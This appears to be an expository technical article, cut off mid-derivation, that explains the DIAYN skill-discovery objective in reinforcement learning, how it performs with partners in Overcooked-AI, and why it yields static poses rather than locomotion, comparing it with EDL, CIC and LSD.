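# Unsupervised skill discovery with a partner: DIAYN, irrelevant state differences and coordination

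## Skills, mutual information and partners: the background

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns several distinguishable behaviours, or skills, before it has any task to perform. These skills should make later tasks quicker to learn, especially when rewards are rare. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method, DIAYN, in *Diversity is All You Need*. It rewards an agent for reaching states that reveal which skill it is using. They designed DIAYN for an agent acting alone, but other researchers have since tried to use such skills in teamwork with a person or another program.

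In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment (s) and takes an action (a). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward (r). A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The reward normally comes from a task, such as points for serving a dish. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that the training program computes only from what the agent itself observes, not from a task.

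A skill is what the policy does under a particular label, z. The policy takes z as a second input alongside the state, written π(a|s,z), so the same network behaves differently for each label. DIAYN picks z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Nobody decides in advance what the labels mean. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" this way, some labels produced running forwards, and others produced running backwards, flipping or falling over.

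### Mutual information, with two skills

How distinguishable are two skills? Information theory gives an exact measure, which starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a random quantity. If the label Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z).

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Two equally likely skills have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, once an observer has looked at the state S. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

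I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

Suppose skill 1 walks to the left end of a corridor and skill 2 to the right end. The end where the agent is found identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats. If the agent slips and each skill reaches its own end only nine times in ten, an agent found at the left end has a 90% chance of following skill 1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.325 nats, and the mutual information falls to 0.368 nats. If both skills wander at random, the mutual information is zero.

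Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the label. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, for two equally likely skills and ln 6, about 1.79 nats, for six. The formula also doesn't include distance, so two skills that reliably finish one step apart give the same 0.693 nats as two that finish at opposite ends of the corridor.

Raising e to the power of the mutual information, measured in nats, gives the equivalent number of distinguishable outcomes. In an example from *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), which predates DIAYN, an agent's actions changed which two handwritten digits appeared in an image. There were 100 possible digit pairs, and the agent reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to about 99.5 outcomes.

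### Choosing among skills

An agent with a set of skills still needs a way to choose among them. This is usually done with a two-level policy, an idea that goes back to the "options" framework of the 1990s. The upper level, the manager, picks a skill based on the state, π_hi(z|s). The lower level, the controller, picks actions based on the state and that skill, π_lo(a|s,z). A termination rule decides when the skill ends and the manager chooses again. In training, the manager's reward for choosing a skill is all the task reward the team receives while that skill is running, so the manager learns which skills lead to high reward in which situations.

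Methods differ in how they decide when a skill ends. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) runs each skill for a random 20 to 40 steps, so the manager makes between 10 and 20 choices in a 400-step game. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) introduces IAD, which instead learns a function β(z,s) that gives the probability of stopping skill z in state s. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) introduces PASD, which also learns when to stop.

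DIAYN learns its skills first and trains the manager later, when a task reward exists. Loo and colleagues train both levels together on the task, as do IAD and PASD. If task reward is the only signal in joint training, the different labels can all end up producing the same high-reward behaviour, a failure known as skill collapse.

### Adding a partner

With one agent, the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. With two, it depends on both actions:

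sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ, aₜᵖ),

where aᵖ is the partner's action. Both players receive the same reward. The formal name for this setting is a two-player Markov game, here a fully cooperative one. The learning agent controls only half of what happens, and the same action in the same state can lead somewhere different with a different partner.

In the IAD and PASD experiments, the training program draws a partner at random from a population of 16 pretrained policies at the start of each episode. The partner's policy stays the same until the episode ends, but the agent cannot observe it directly. The agent can observe the whole environment and still not know whether its partner is quick or slow, or which jobs the partner prefers. These habits become apparent only over time, so Ahmad and colleagues give the manager a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps.

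An agent succeeds if it earns high reward with partners it did not meet in training. Both studies test this with a second population that shares no members with the training population. They build both populations by the same procedure, so the new partners are similar in kind to the training partners, which makes this a less demanding test than pairing the agent with a human.

The simplest way to train a team is self-play, in which one learning process controls both players and improves them together. Teams trained like this can settle on arbitrary conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pick a lever without communicating and earn one point if they pick the same one. A self-play pair soon agrees on a lever and scores every time. Players from different training runs have probably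 settled on different levers, and two strangers choosing at random match only one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, strangers do best to choose it, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play agents never choose it, because they can get the full point with their training partner.

In cross-play, researchers run the same training method several times, then pair agents from different runs. The difference between the self-play score and the cross-play score measures how far the agents depend on having trained together.

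### Overcooked-AI

Most of the evidence on skills and partners comes from one benchmark. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it.

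There are five standard kitchens. The smallest is Cramped Room. The version in CoGrid, a library for building grid games, is a four-by-five grid with one pot, two stacks of onions, one stack of plates, one delivery point and counters around the edge. The table describes what each kitchen requires, based on Carroll and colleagues and the fuller descriptions in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The scores come from *OvercookedV2* (2025), in which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them with one another.

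| Layout | What it demands | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way while keeping the single pot busy | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Taking the role that suits one's side: one cook is nearer the onions, the other nearer the serving area | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving round a narrow loop in compatible directions | 214 | 96 |
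| Forced Coordination | Passing items across a counter, since neither cook can complete a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over the central counter instead of carrying them round it | 163 | 59 |

In the first two kitchens, agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners. In Counter Circuit, they make about eight soups with a training partner but only about three with a stranger. Carroll and colleagues found a similar weakness when they paired self-play agents with a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. The agents scored far worse with the proxy than with themselves. Games with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

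Gessler and colleagues argue that much of this gap comes from unfamiliar states rather than from clashing conventions, as with the levers. An agent trained only with itself meets a narrow range of situations, and a stranger who moves a little differently can lead it into states it has never encountered. To test this, the researchers collected states from games between different agents and started training episodes from those states. Each agent still played only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The gap shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. That seems right for Forced Coordination, but more than half the gap remained in Coordination Ring, so something besides unfamiliar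 states may contribute there.

The game also leaves players little to guess. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the state includes the position and facing direction of both cooks, every object and the status of the pots, and both players can see all of it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that the five original kitchens have only one recipe, so a player is uncertain only about where its partner will go.

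### Where differences between states come from

Two snapshots of a kitchen can differ for three reasons: the agent did something, the partner did something, or the environment changed by itself.

Changes of the last kind are environmental noise. Skill discovery has a natural defence against it, because a feature that varies independently of the skill carries no information about the skill. *Variational Intrinsic Control* includes a grid world with two randomly moving distractors, which the agent observes but must learn to ignore. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that, assuming an ideal observer of the skills, objectives of this family have solutions that ignore features irrelevant to control. Filtering out noise can matter a lot. *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020) compares an agent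 that learns from every change in its surroundings with one that learns only from changes it caused. The first learned to pick up a ball faster when nothing else moved. With two or three moving "demons" in the room, it failed to learn the task in some variants, while the second did about as well as before.

Overcooked, however, has almost no noise of this sort. Apart from the pot's timer, the kitchen changes only when a cook acts. Useless differences between skills will therefore usually come from the agent's own actions, such as standing on one tile rather than its neighbour, and the defence against noise does not prevent these.

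An agent can influence where its partner goes, by blocking a corridor for example, but it cannot change the partner's underlying policy during the game, and that policy determines which response will work. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) treats controllability and relevance as separate questions and tests all four combinations in small artificial environments. When the agent needed to know a feature it could not control, four methods that learned without reward failed to retain that feature. A simple classifier reading their internal representations could recover it barely better than chance. A method that also learned to predict reward retained it perfectly, and rewards on 2 per cent of the training data were enough for partial recovery. These experiments concern how a network represents what it observes and involve no skills or partners,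 but they show that a measure of control can be a poor guide to what the agent needs to know.

### What "spurious" means here

In DIAYN, the skill label causally affects the state, because the policy takes the label as input and chooses the actions that move the agent. The correlation between skill and state is therefore not spurious in the statistical sense, in which neither variable causes the other, as when both have a common cause. Critics who say that DIAYN's skills exploit spurious differences between states are wrong by that definition.

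Machine-learning researchers generally use the term "spurious correlation" loosely. Bell and Wang's (2024) literature review, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that few papers rely on a formal causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a human would use, or does harm. Critics of DIAYN object mainly to irrelevance and partly to failure on new data. Ahmad and colleagues describe the problem as shortcut learning, in which an agent meets its training objective through an easy feature that doesn't help it coordinate.

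DIAYN receives no task and no description of a future partner while it learns its skills. Eysenbach and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the same skills can then serve many tasks, and they acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. The objective doesn't specify which differences will be useful, and that can depend on the partner. In Coordination Ring, a cook working alone may do about as well going clockwise as anticlockwise, but when a second cook is coming the other way, the choice of direction can determine whether they serve any soup.

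## DIAYN: rewarding states that reveal the skill

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted each skill to lead the agent to its own set of states. They also wanted an observer to recognise the skill from those states and not from the actions, and they wanted the agent to act as randomly as it could without becoming unrecognisable. Their objective has one term for each of these aims:

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

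The first term is the mutual information between state and skill. I(A;Z|S) measures how much more the action reveals about the skill once the state is known, and the minus sign makes this a penalty. H(A|S) is the randomness of the actions in a given state when all skills are pooled.

The first term is H(Z) − H(Z|S), as before, and the penalty expands in the same way:

I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z).

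Substituting these into the objective produces H(A|S) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

To maximise F, the agent needs a wide spread of skill labels (high H(Z)), states that leave little doubt about the label (low H(Z|S)) and random actions within each skill (high H(A|S,Z)).

Belikov rewrites the mutual information as I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). H(S) rises when the skills together visit more states, which makes the objective look like a reward for exploration, but I(S;Z) cannot exceed ln N for N equally likely skills. Once every state identifies its skill, visiting more states raises H(S) and H(S|Z) by the same amount, so I(S;Z) does not increase.

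DIAYN distinguishes skills by states rather than actions because an observer can't see actions that have no effect on the environment. If a robot arm grips a cup and the cup doesn't move, nobody watching can tell how hard the arm is gripping. Two skills that differ only in grip strength have the same effect on the world, so Eysenbach and colleagues did not want to count them as different. In Overcooked, the same rule would exclude signaling a skill by pressing "interact" at an empty counter. (Two later methods for teamwork, including IAD, reward distinct actions instead.) The rule excludes less on a robot whose state includes the angles of its joints, since almost any movement changes that state. Belikov points out that such an agent can wave its limbs in patterns that are easy to classify.

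### From the objective to a reward

To compute H(Z|S) exactly, the training program would need p(z|s), the true probability of each skill given a state. That depends on how often every skill visits every state, which is impractical to calculate outside very small environments. DIAYN therefore trains a discriminator, a network that reads a state and assigns a probability q(z|s) to each skill. The two are related by

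E[ln p(z|s)] = E[ln q(z|s)] + E[KL(p‖q)],

where E denotes an average over the states that the skills visit, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so using q in place of p can only underestimate the objective. This gives a lower bound:

F ≥ H(A|S,Z) + E[ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)].

The bound is exact when the discriminator is perfect. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) proves that, for a fixed set of skills, training the discriminator to put more probability on the correct label shrinks the KL gap, so ordinary classifier training tightens the bound.

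The expression inside the last average becomes the agent's reward at each step:

r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z).

With six equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/6 and −ln p(z) is 1.79, so the reward depends only on the probability that the discriminator assigns to the skill being run.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | −2.81 |
| 16.7% (chance) | 0 |
| 50% | 1.10 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
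| 100% | 1.79 |

An agent gains 1.74 nats per step when the discriminator goes from being unable to recognise its skill to recognising it with 95% confidence. Going from 95% confidence to certainty adds only 0.05 nats. So if the discriminator can already tell two neighbouring positions apart with 95% confidence, the agent has almost no reason to move the skills further apart.

With equally likely skills, −ln p(z) is the same at every step, but Eysenbach and colleagues kept it so that chance performance earns zero reward. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and an agent that could end its episode early, as the simulated hopper can by falling over, would learn to do so. They note that one can drop the term in environments where finishing quickly is desirable, such as mountain car, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill.

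### The training loop

Eysenbach and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards random actions as well as high returns. Two later papers that build on DIAYN, *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) and *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), set out the steps in detail:

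1. The program draws a label z at random and starts an episode.
2. At each step the policy reads the state and the label and chooses an action. The program stores the result in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
3. The program takes a batch of stored steps and runs the discriminator on the states that the actions led to. This gives the reward for each step.
4. Soft actor-critic updates the policy to earn more of this reward. It also updates the critic, a network that estimates future reward.
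5. The discriminator trains on the same kind of data, with the label that was running as the correct answer.

Because the program calculates rewards when it samples from the buffer, the reward for an old step can change as the discriminator improves. Changing rewards can make learning unstable. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra found that a similar algorithm failed with neural networks until they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. DIAYN seems to have been more stable. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed had little effect on the skills. They credit this partly to cooperation between the policy and discriminator, since a change that makes a skill easier to recognise helps both.

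The discriminator predicts the skill from a single state, but the policy maximises reward over the whole episode, so skills can share some states. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by starting an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The agent learned skills that went down the same hallway and then separated in the room, giving up reward at first for more later. When skills can differ recognisably from the start, though, maximising total reward favours doing so. With six skills, an agent that spends 100 steps in states where the discriminator can only guess its skill gives up about 174 nats of reward, ignoring discounting.

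### Why the label distribution stays fixed

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), by Gregor and colleagues, also rewards behaviour that reveals the agent's choice. Its discriminator uses only the state in which a skill ends, whereas DIAYN's uses every state along the way. VIC can also learn p(z), the probability of choosing each skill, which helps when some skills are duplicates. Suppose an agent has three skills, and two of them always end in the same place. To make its outcomes as varied as possible, the agent should choose the distinct skill half the time and split the other half between the duplicates. A learned distribution can make that adjustment, while a uniform one chooses the duplicates two-thirds of the time.

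Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning p(z) during training concentrated practice on a few skills. They modified DIAYN to set p(z) in proportion to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of ln q(z|s) while skill z runs. The program then chooses a skill recognised with 95% confidence nearly six times as often as one recognised at a chance level of one in six. The favoured skill gets more practice and becomes even easier to recognise, while the neglected skills barely train. They call this the Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that build on themselves. They began with 50 skills and measured the effective number in use as e raised to the power H(Z). It fell roughly tenfold on half cheetah, mountain car and inverted pendulum (a cart balancing a pole). DIAYN keeps p(z) uniform, so the effective number stays at 50 and every skill keeps getting practice.

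This experiment tested VIC's learned distribution inside DIAYN rather than repeating the original VIC experiments. In their grid world with 30 skills, Gregor and colleagues kept the distribution uniform, and the learned skills reached different places. The DIAYN result is good evidence against learning p(z) while the skills are still developing, but it doesn't show that VIC as a whole collapses.

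### What the entropy term adds

Eysenbach and colleagues used H(A|S,Z), the randomness of actions within a skill, to address the problem of skills that are distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. A skill that acts randomly near states visited by another skill will sometimes enter those states and become harder to recognise. In principle, then, a skill that must be both random and recognisable will move well away from the others.

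DIAYN's results depend on α, the weight on the entropy term. "Diversity Is All You Need" sets α to 0.1 and tests the effect of varying it with a simulated point moving around a box. At low values, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. Higher values produced a more varied set of states, but at still higher values the actions became so random that the skills were hard for the discriminator to tell apart. Choosing α therefore means balancing varied states against distinguishable skills, and the objective doesn't determine the right value for a new environment.

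Random actions are also a limited way to explore. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that DIAYN depends mainly on unguided exploration to generate different behaviours, and that mutual information only organises them. *COLLIE* (2026) similarly argues that maximising mutual information does not encourage exploration and can produce static behaviour. Gregor and colleagues had already identified part of the reason in VIC. When an agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not yet learned which skill leads there, so it probably predicts the wrong one. The agent then receives a low reward and learns to avoid that state. DIAYN's reward has the same form, so it should have the same problem.

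### The best skills in a grid world

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out good solutions by hand for a small N × N grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. They assume that episodes are long enough for each skill to settle into a stable pattern of visits. Suppose there are two skills, one that visits every square in the top half equally often and one that does the same in the bottom half. The agent's square then shows which skill it is using, so H(Z|S) is zero and the information part of the objective reaches its maximum, ln 2.

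The entropy term makes this split slightly imperfect. Inside its half, a skill can choose all four moves equally often, for an entropy of ln 4, but along the border it must avoid moving into the other half. This lowers the average entropy over the grid by ln 4/(2N), or about 0.07 nats on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.007 on a 100 × 100 grid. Since the loss arises only at the border, the objective is higher for shorter borders. The best dividing line therefore runs across the short dimension of a long rectangular room, and through the doorway when two rooms are joined by one.

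Eysenbach and colleagues describe the even split as the unique optimum, but their proof doesn't establish that. The information part of the argument requires only that the two skills never share a square, so two skills that stay in different corners also get ln 2 from the information term. Each can also keep an action entropy of ln 2 without moving, by choosing at random between the two moves that the walls block. On a 10 × 10 grid with α at 0.1, the even split scores about 0.82 nats and the corner skills about 0.76. That difference of 0.06 nats is the only incentive to use the rest of the grid, and it comes entirely from the entropy term.

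Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example in which even that incentive disappears. An agent with two skills starts in one state and has three actions. "Read" takes it to one of two states, depending on an unknown fact about the environment, and so reveals that fact. The other two actions each lead to a fixed "label" state and reveal nothing. The agent then stays where it arrives. If both skills sometimes chose "read", they would sometimes end in the same state, and an observer could not tell them apart. At the optimum, at most one skill reads, so the agent discovers the fact in at most half its runs. It can also reach the same maximum score without ever reading. The entropy term makes no difference, because the agent can collect the full bonus by acting randomly after it arrives, when its actions have no effect. Viteri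 and colleagues assume a perfect discriminator and score the states where the agent ends up, so the problem is caused by the objective rather than by imperfect training.

Belikov describes a similar case in continuous space. An agent starts at the centre of a disc and observes its position. Its skills can divide the disc into wedges, and each wedge identifies its skill even close to the centre, so the agent can earn a high reward without going far. Adding more skills may only make the wedges thinner.

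### The 2018 experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested DIAYN on a point that could move freely around a square. It learned six skills that started from the centre and spread out in different directions. On mountain car and inverted pendulum, DIAYN found several ways to solve each task without receiving the task reward. Some mountain-car skills reversed first to build speed, while others started forwards, rolled back and then turned round to reach the top.

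They then tested the method on three simulated robots: the half cheetah already described, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. The hopper learned to balance, dive, and hop forwards and backwards. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard task, at the lower end of the 1,000 to 3,000 range for ordinary algorithms trained directly on the reward. The ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line, and none of its skills scored above 1,000. An ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000, because the task includes a bonus for surviving.

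The skills were still useful as a starting point. For each robot, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill with the highest task reward and continued training it on that reward. All three robots learned faster than they did from random initial weights. Eysenbach and colleagues did not count the steps spent learning the skills, reasoning that this earlier training is free or can serve many tasks.

For harder tasks, the researchers trained a manager to choose among the skills. In the hurdles task, the cheetah had to bound over boxes 25 centimetres high, placed three metres apart, and the manager chose a new skill every 10 steps. In the navigation task, the ant started at the centre of a square with four-metre sides and had to visit five waypoints at its corners in order, returning to the first corner. It received one point for each waypoint and nothing in between, and the manager chose a new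 skill every 100 steps. DIAYN beat all three comparison methods: soft actor-critic and TRPO, which are standard algorithms trained directly on the task, and VIME, which adds a bonus for exploration. These 2018 comparisons support the idea that skills help when rewards are rare. They cannot show that DIAYN's skills are better than those found by another skill-discovery method, because none of the three methods had a ready-made set of skills.

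### Showing the discriminator only the centre of mass

On the ant task, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried a variant called "DIAYN+prior". The ant's full state has 111 dimensions, and a difference in any of them can help the discriminator identify a skill. In this variant, the discriminator saw only the ant's centre of mass. The reward changed from ln q(z|s) − ln p(z) to

r = ln q(z|f(s)) − ln p(z),

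where f(s) is the part of the state that the discriminator is allowed to use. The policy still saw the full state, since it needed the legs to walk.

The variant scored higher on navigation than ordinary DIAYN, probably because it removed the easy ways to earn reward. Bending a leg differently for each skill no longer helped unless it also moved the centre of mass. The upper limit on the information was still ln N, but the ant could approach it only by moving its body to different places for different skills.

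The chosen feature also contained a lot of knowledge about the task. The ant scored a point when its centre of mass came within half a metre of the correct waypoint, so the discriminator received the same quantity that the task reward was based on. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a form of supervision and say the improvement was unsurprising. They used the prior in no other experiment and did not test a poorly chosen feature for comparison. Though only one result on one task, it was an early sign that the discriminator's input features can determine which skills an agent learns.

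However, the right feature doesn't guarantee large differences, because the reward still doesn't measure distance. *One After Another* (2022) compared DIAYN with newer methods and also gave DIAYN's discriminator chosen features instead of the full state. DIAYN's results on the ant still looked weak, although the paper attributes much of the apparent gap to the very large area used to plot them.

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test on a simulated four-legged robot in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*. They gave one set of skill labels to the robot's position and another to its heading, and trained both with DIAYN's reward. The position skills scored 1.36 on their measure of diversity, compared with 9.83 when they applied METRA, a later method that favours covering long distances, to both features. For heading, DIAYN's reward scored 1.81 and METRA scored 0.21. Their explanation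 is that a robot can turn only so far before it faces the same way again, but it can keep walking indefinitely. They then trained a manager to use the skills to reach goals up to 15 metres away. With DIAYN's reward on both features, the robot reached the goal in about 4% of attempts and ran out of time in nearly all the rest. With METRA for position and DIAYN for heading, it succeeded in about 80%.

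## The ant that poses instead of walking

In the experiments by Cathomen and colleagues, the discriminator received only a robot's position and heading. When it receives the whole state, DIAYN can produce skills that don't travel. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), Park, Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN on the simulated four-legged ant without choosing features in advance. The ant learned to hold various postures and stayed roughly where it was.

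Their version of DIAYN used continuous skills, so z was a pair of numbers drawn from a normal distribution instead of one of N labels, and the discriminator estimated both numbers. Training lasted two million episodes of up to 200 steps, and the researchers ran every experiment eight times. To measure coverage, they divided the floor into 1 × 1 squares, recorded 200 episodes with randomly chosen skills and counted the squares that the ant entered. They published the counts only as a graph, without exact figures. Their own method, LSD, covered the most squares, including more than a version of DIAYN whose discriminator received only the ant's x and y coordinates.

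They also measured how much the full state changed between the start and end of an episode. On the ant and the half cheetah, DIAYN's skills changed the state less than a policy that acted at random, so training had made the robots more static. Park and colleagues explain that a robot that keeps still is more predictable, which makes its skill easier to recognise. A manager that used DIAYN's skills to get the cheetah over hurdles also did worse with skills trained for two million episodes than with skills trained for 500,000.

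DIAYN also produces poses when its skills are discrete. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used 16 discrete skills and again got only poses from DIAYN on the ant and the half cheetah. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, found the same with 100 discrete skills on a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. When the discriminator received the robot's velocities, tilt and joints, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but in most skills the robot stood still in different poses. The skills covered 22.2% of the range of velocities and tilts, compared with 42.9% when the discriminator received only velocities. The best version covered 58.7%. It used separate discriminators for velocities, tilt and joints, so the robot could not earn the full reward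 by varying its joints alone.

The coverage figures of Cui and colleagues do not measure variety in the joints, where the posing skills differed. Their reward also penalised torque and abrupt joint movements, which favours standing still. But every version had the same penalties, so the penalties cannot explain why the version using the full state did worst.

DIAYN's robots moved more in the 2018 experiments, and the simulator may be part of the reason. In the OpenAI Gym version of the hopper, an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. A recognisable skill earns a positive reward at every step, so the hopper has an incentive to stay upright. In the DeepMind Control version, every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran DIAYN on both versions in *CIC*, and it scored well in Gym but close to zero in DeepMind Control. In Gym, an agent that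 received a reward of 1 for every step scored higher than DIAYN, so some of the hopper's success in 2018 probably came from the rule about falling.

### Why a small difference is enough

Once every state identifies its skill, mutual information has reached its ceiling, H(Z), and further differences earn nothing. Laskin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has four skills in a 10 × 10 grid. If each skill takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell, an observer can always identify the skill. The information is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the most that four skills can provide. The agent has visited four of the hundred cells, and going to the four corners would earn it no more. (This example leaves out DIAYN's entropy term, which gives a slight incentive to spread out.)

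The ceiling explains why skills stop moving apart once an observer can distinguish them. A second property explains why they may start with tiny differences. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the state:

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z).

Dividing every coordinate by 1,000 moves skills that were metres apart to within millimetres of each other, but it doesn't change the mutual information between skills and states. The objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and Park and colleagues argue that training settles on whichever is easiest to learn. Posing is easier for an ant than walking, because it can bend a leg in a few timesteps but has to coordinate all four legs for much longer to walk.

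*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) gives a hypothetical example of a walking robot that raises the tip of one limb by 9 centimetres under one skill and 10 under another. The difference hardly affects how the robot walks, but a good skill predictor, the paper's equivalent of a discriminator, can detect it. The paper also shows a real case in which a robot made much the same clockwise turn under several skills, even though its reward included a term for making skills distinguishable.

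To fix this, they added random noise to the predictor's input. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, even the best possible predictor could tell a height of 9 centimetres from one of 10 only about 69% of the time. The two heights would have to be about 3.3 centimetres apart for it to be right 95% of the time. The noise sets a minimum size for a useful difference, which mutual information alone does not. However, someone has to choose how much noise to add to each variable, and the ceiling still applies once the skills are far enough apart. Xie and colleagues show what happened without the noise but do not measure how much it helped.

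DIAYN doesn't reward environmental noise, so it tends to learn skills that differ in small ways the agent can control. Joint angles are ideal for this because the agent can set them quickly and precisely.

Some other ways of discovering skills lack this protection against noise. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) builds skills around features of the screen that change slowly. These would include a countdown timer or passing traffic, so a skill could earn reward for changes it did not cause. The paper's agent, Wayfarer, avoids this by learning its features partly by predicting its own actions, which favours features it can influence. Wayfarer set the record on ten difficult Atari games for agents that learn from a single stream of experience.

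### Exploring before choosing the skills

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explore, Discover and Learn* that the fault lies in how DIAYN maximises mutual information, not in mutual information itself. They show that, with N discrete skills and perfect estimates of all the probabilities, the agent can receive a reward of up to ln N in a state it already visits but receives zero in a state it has never visited. With four skills, a step into a new state can therefore lower the reward by 1.39 nats. In a maze with narrow openings, most skills from a DIAYN-like method stayed in the first room and reached no further than a randomly initialised policy.

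Their alternative, EDL, has three stages:

1. An exploration method collects states from as much of the environment as possible.
2. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code, learns which code z corresponds to which region of those states.
3. The policy learns to reach the region for each code, with reward ln q(s|z), where q is the autoencoder's estimate of how likely state s is under that code.

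EDL still maximises I(S;Z), but it fixes the distribution of states beforehand. In the 10 × 10 grid, an even distribution would force four skills to divide all hundred cells among them, which would rule out the solution with four neighbouring cells.

The exploration stage must therefore find everything worth doing. That may be manageable in a maze, but an ant can combine its joint angles in an enormous number of ways. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that an agent rewarded for new states could keep finding new joint positions without ever exploring its surroundings. In the 2022 tests on the ant and a simulated humanoid, EDL's exploration stage covered less ground than LSD.

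Laskin and colleagues also blame the way earlier methods estimate mutual information. Their method, CIC, rewards the agent for transitions that are far from their nearest neighbors in its experience, with distance measured in a learned representation. Mutual information does not depend on distance, so CIC's success does not show that the original objective was adequate. They tested CIC on 12 tasks, with two million steps of training without task rewards followed by 100,000 steps on each task. CIC reached 77% of expert performance and DIAYN 40%, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

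On the two-legged walker and a robot arm, DIAYN did worse on all eight tasks than an agent with no earlier training. On the four-legged robot, it did much better than the untrained agent on all four. For standing, it scored 851, compared with 392 for the untrained agent and 761 for CIC. For walking, it scored 576, compared with 229 for the untrained agent and 723 for CIC. These scores suggest that DIAYN's frozen poses can be a good starting point, especially when the task is to stand, although Laskin and colleagues describe them as not particularly useful.

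### Rewarding distance

LSD, short for Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, changes the objective so that larger movements earn more. Park and colleagues began with a discriminator for continuous skills that looks only at the first and last states of an episode, s₀ and s_T. A network φ maps each state to a point with as many coordinates as z, and the discriminator uses the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) as its estimate of the skill. With a normal distribution for the estimate, the objective is to reduce the squared error:

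−½ E‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖².

Expanding the square gives

E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz] − ½ E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant.

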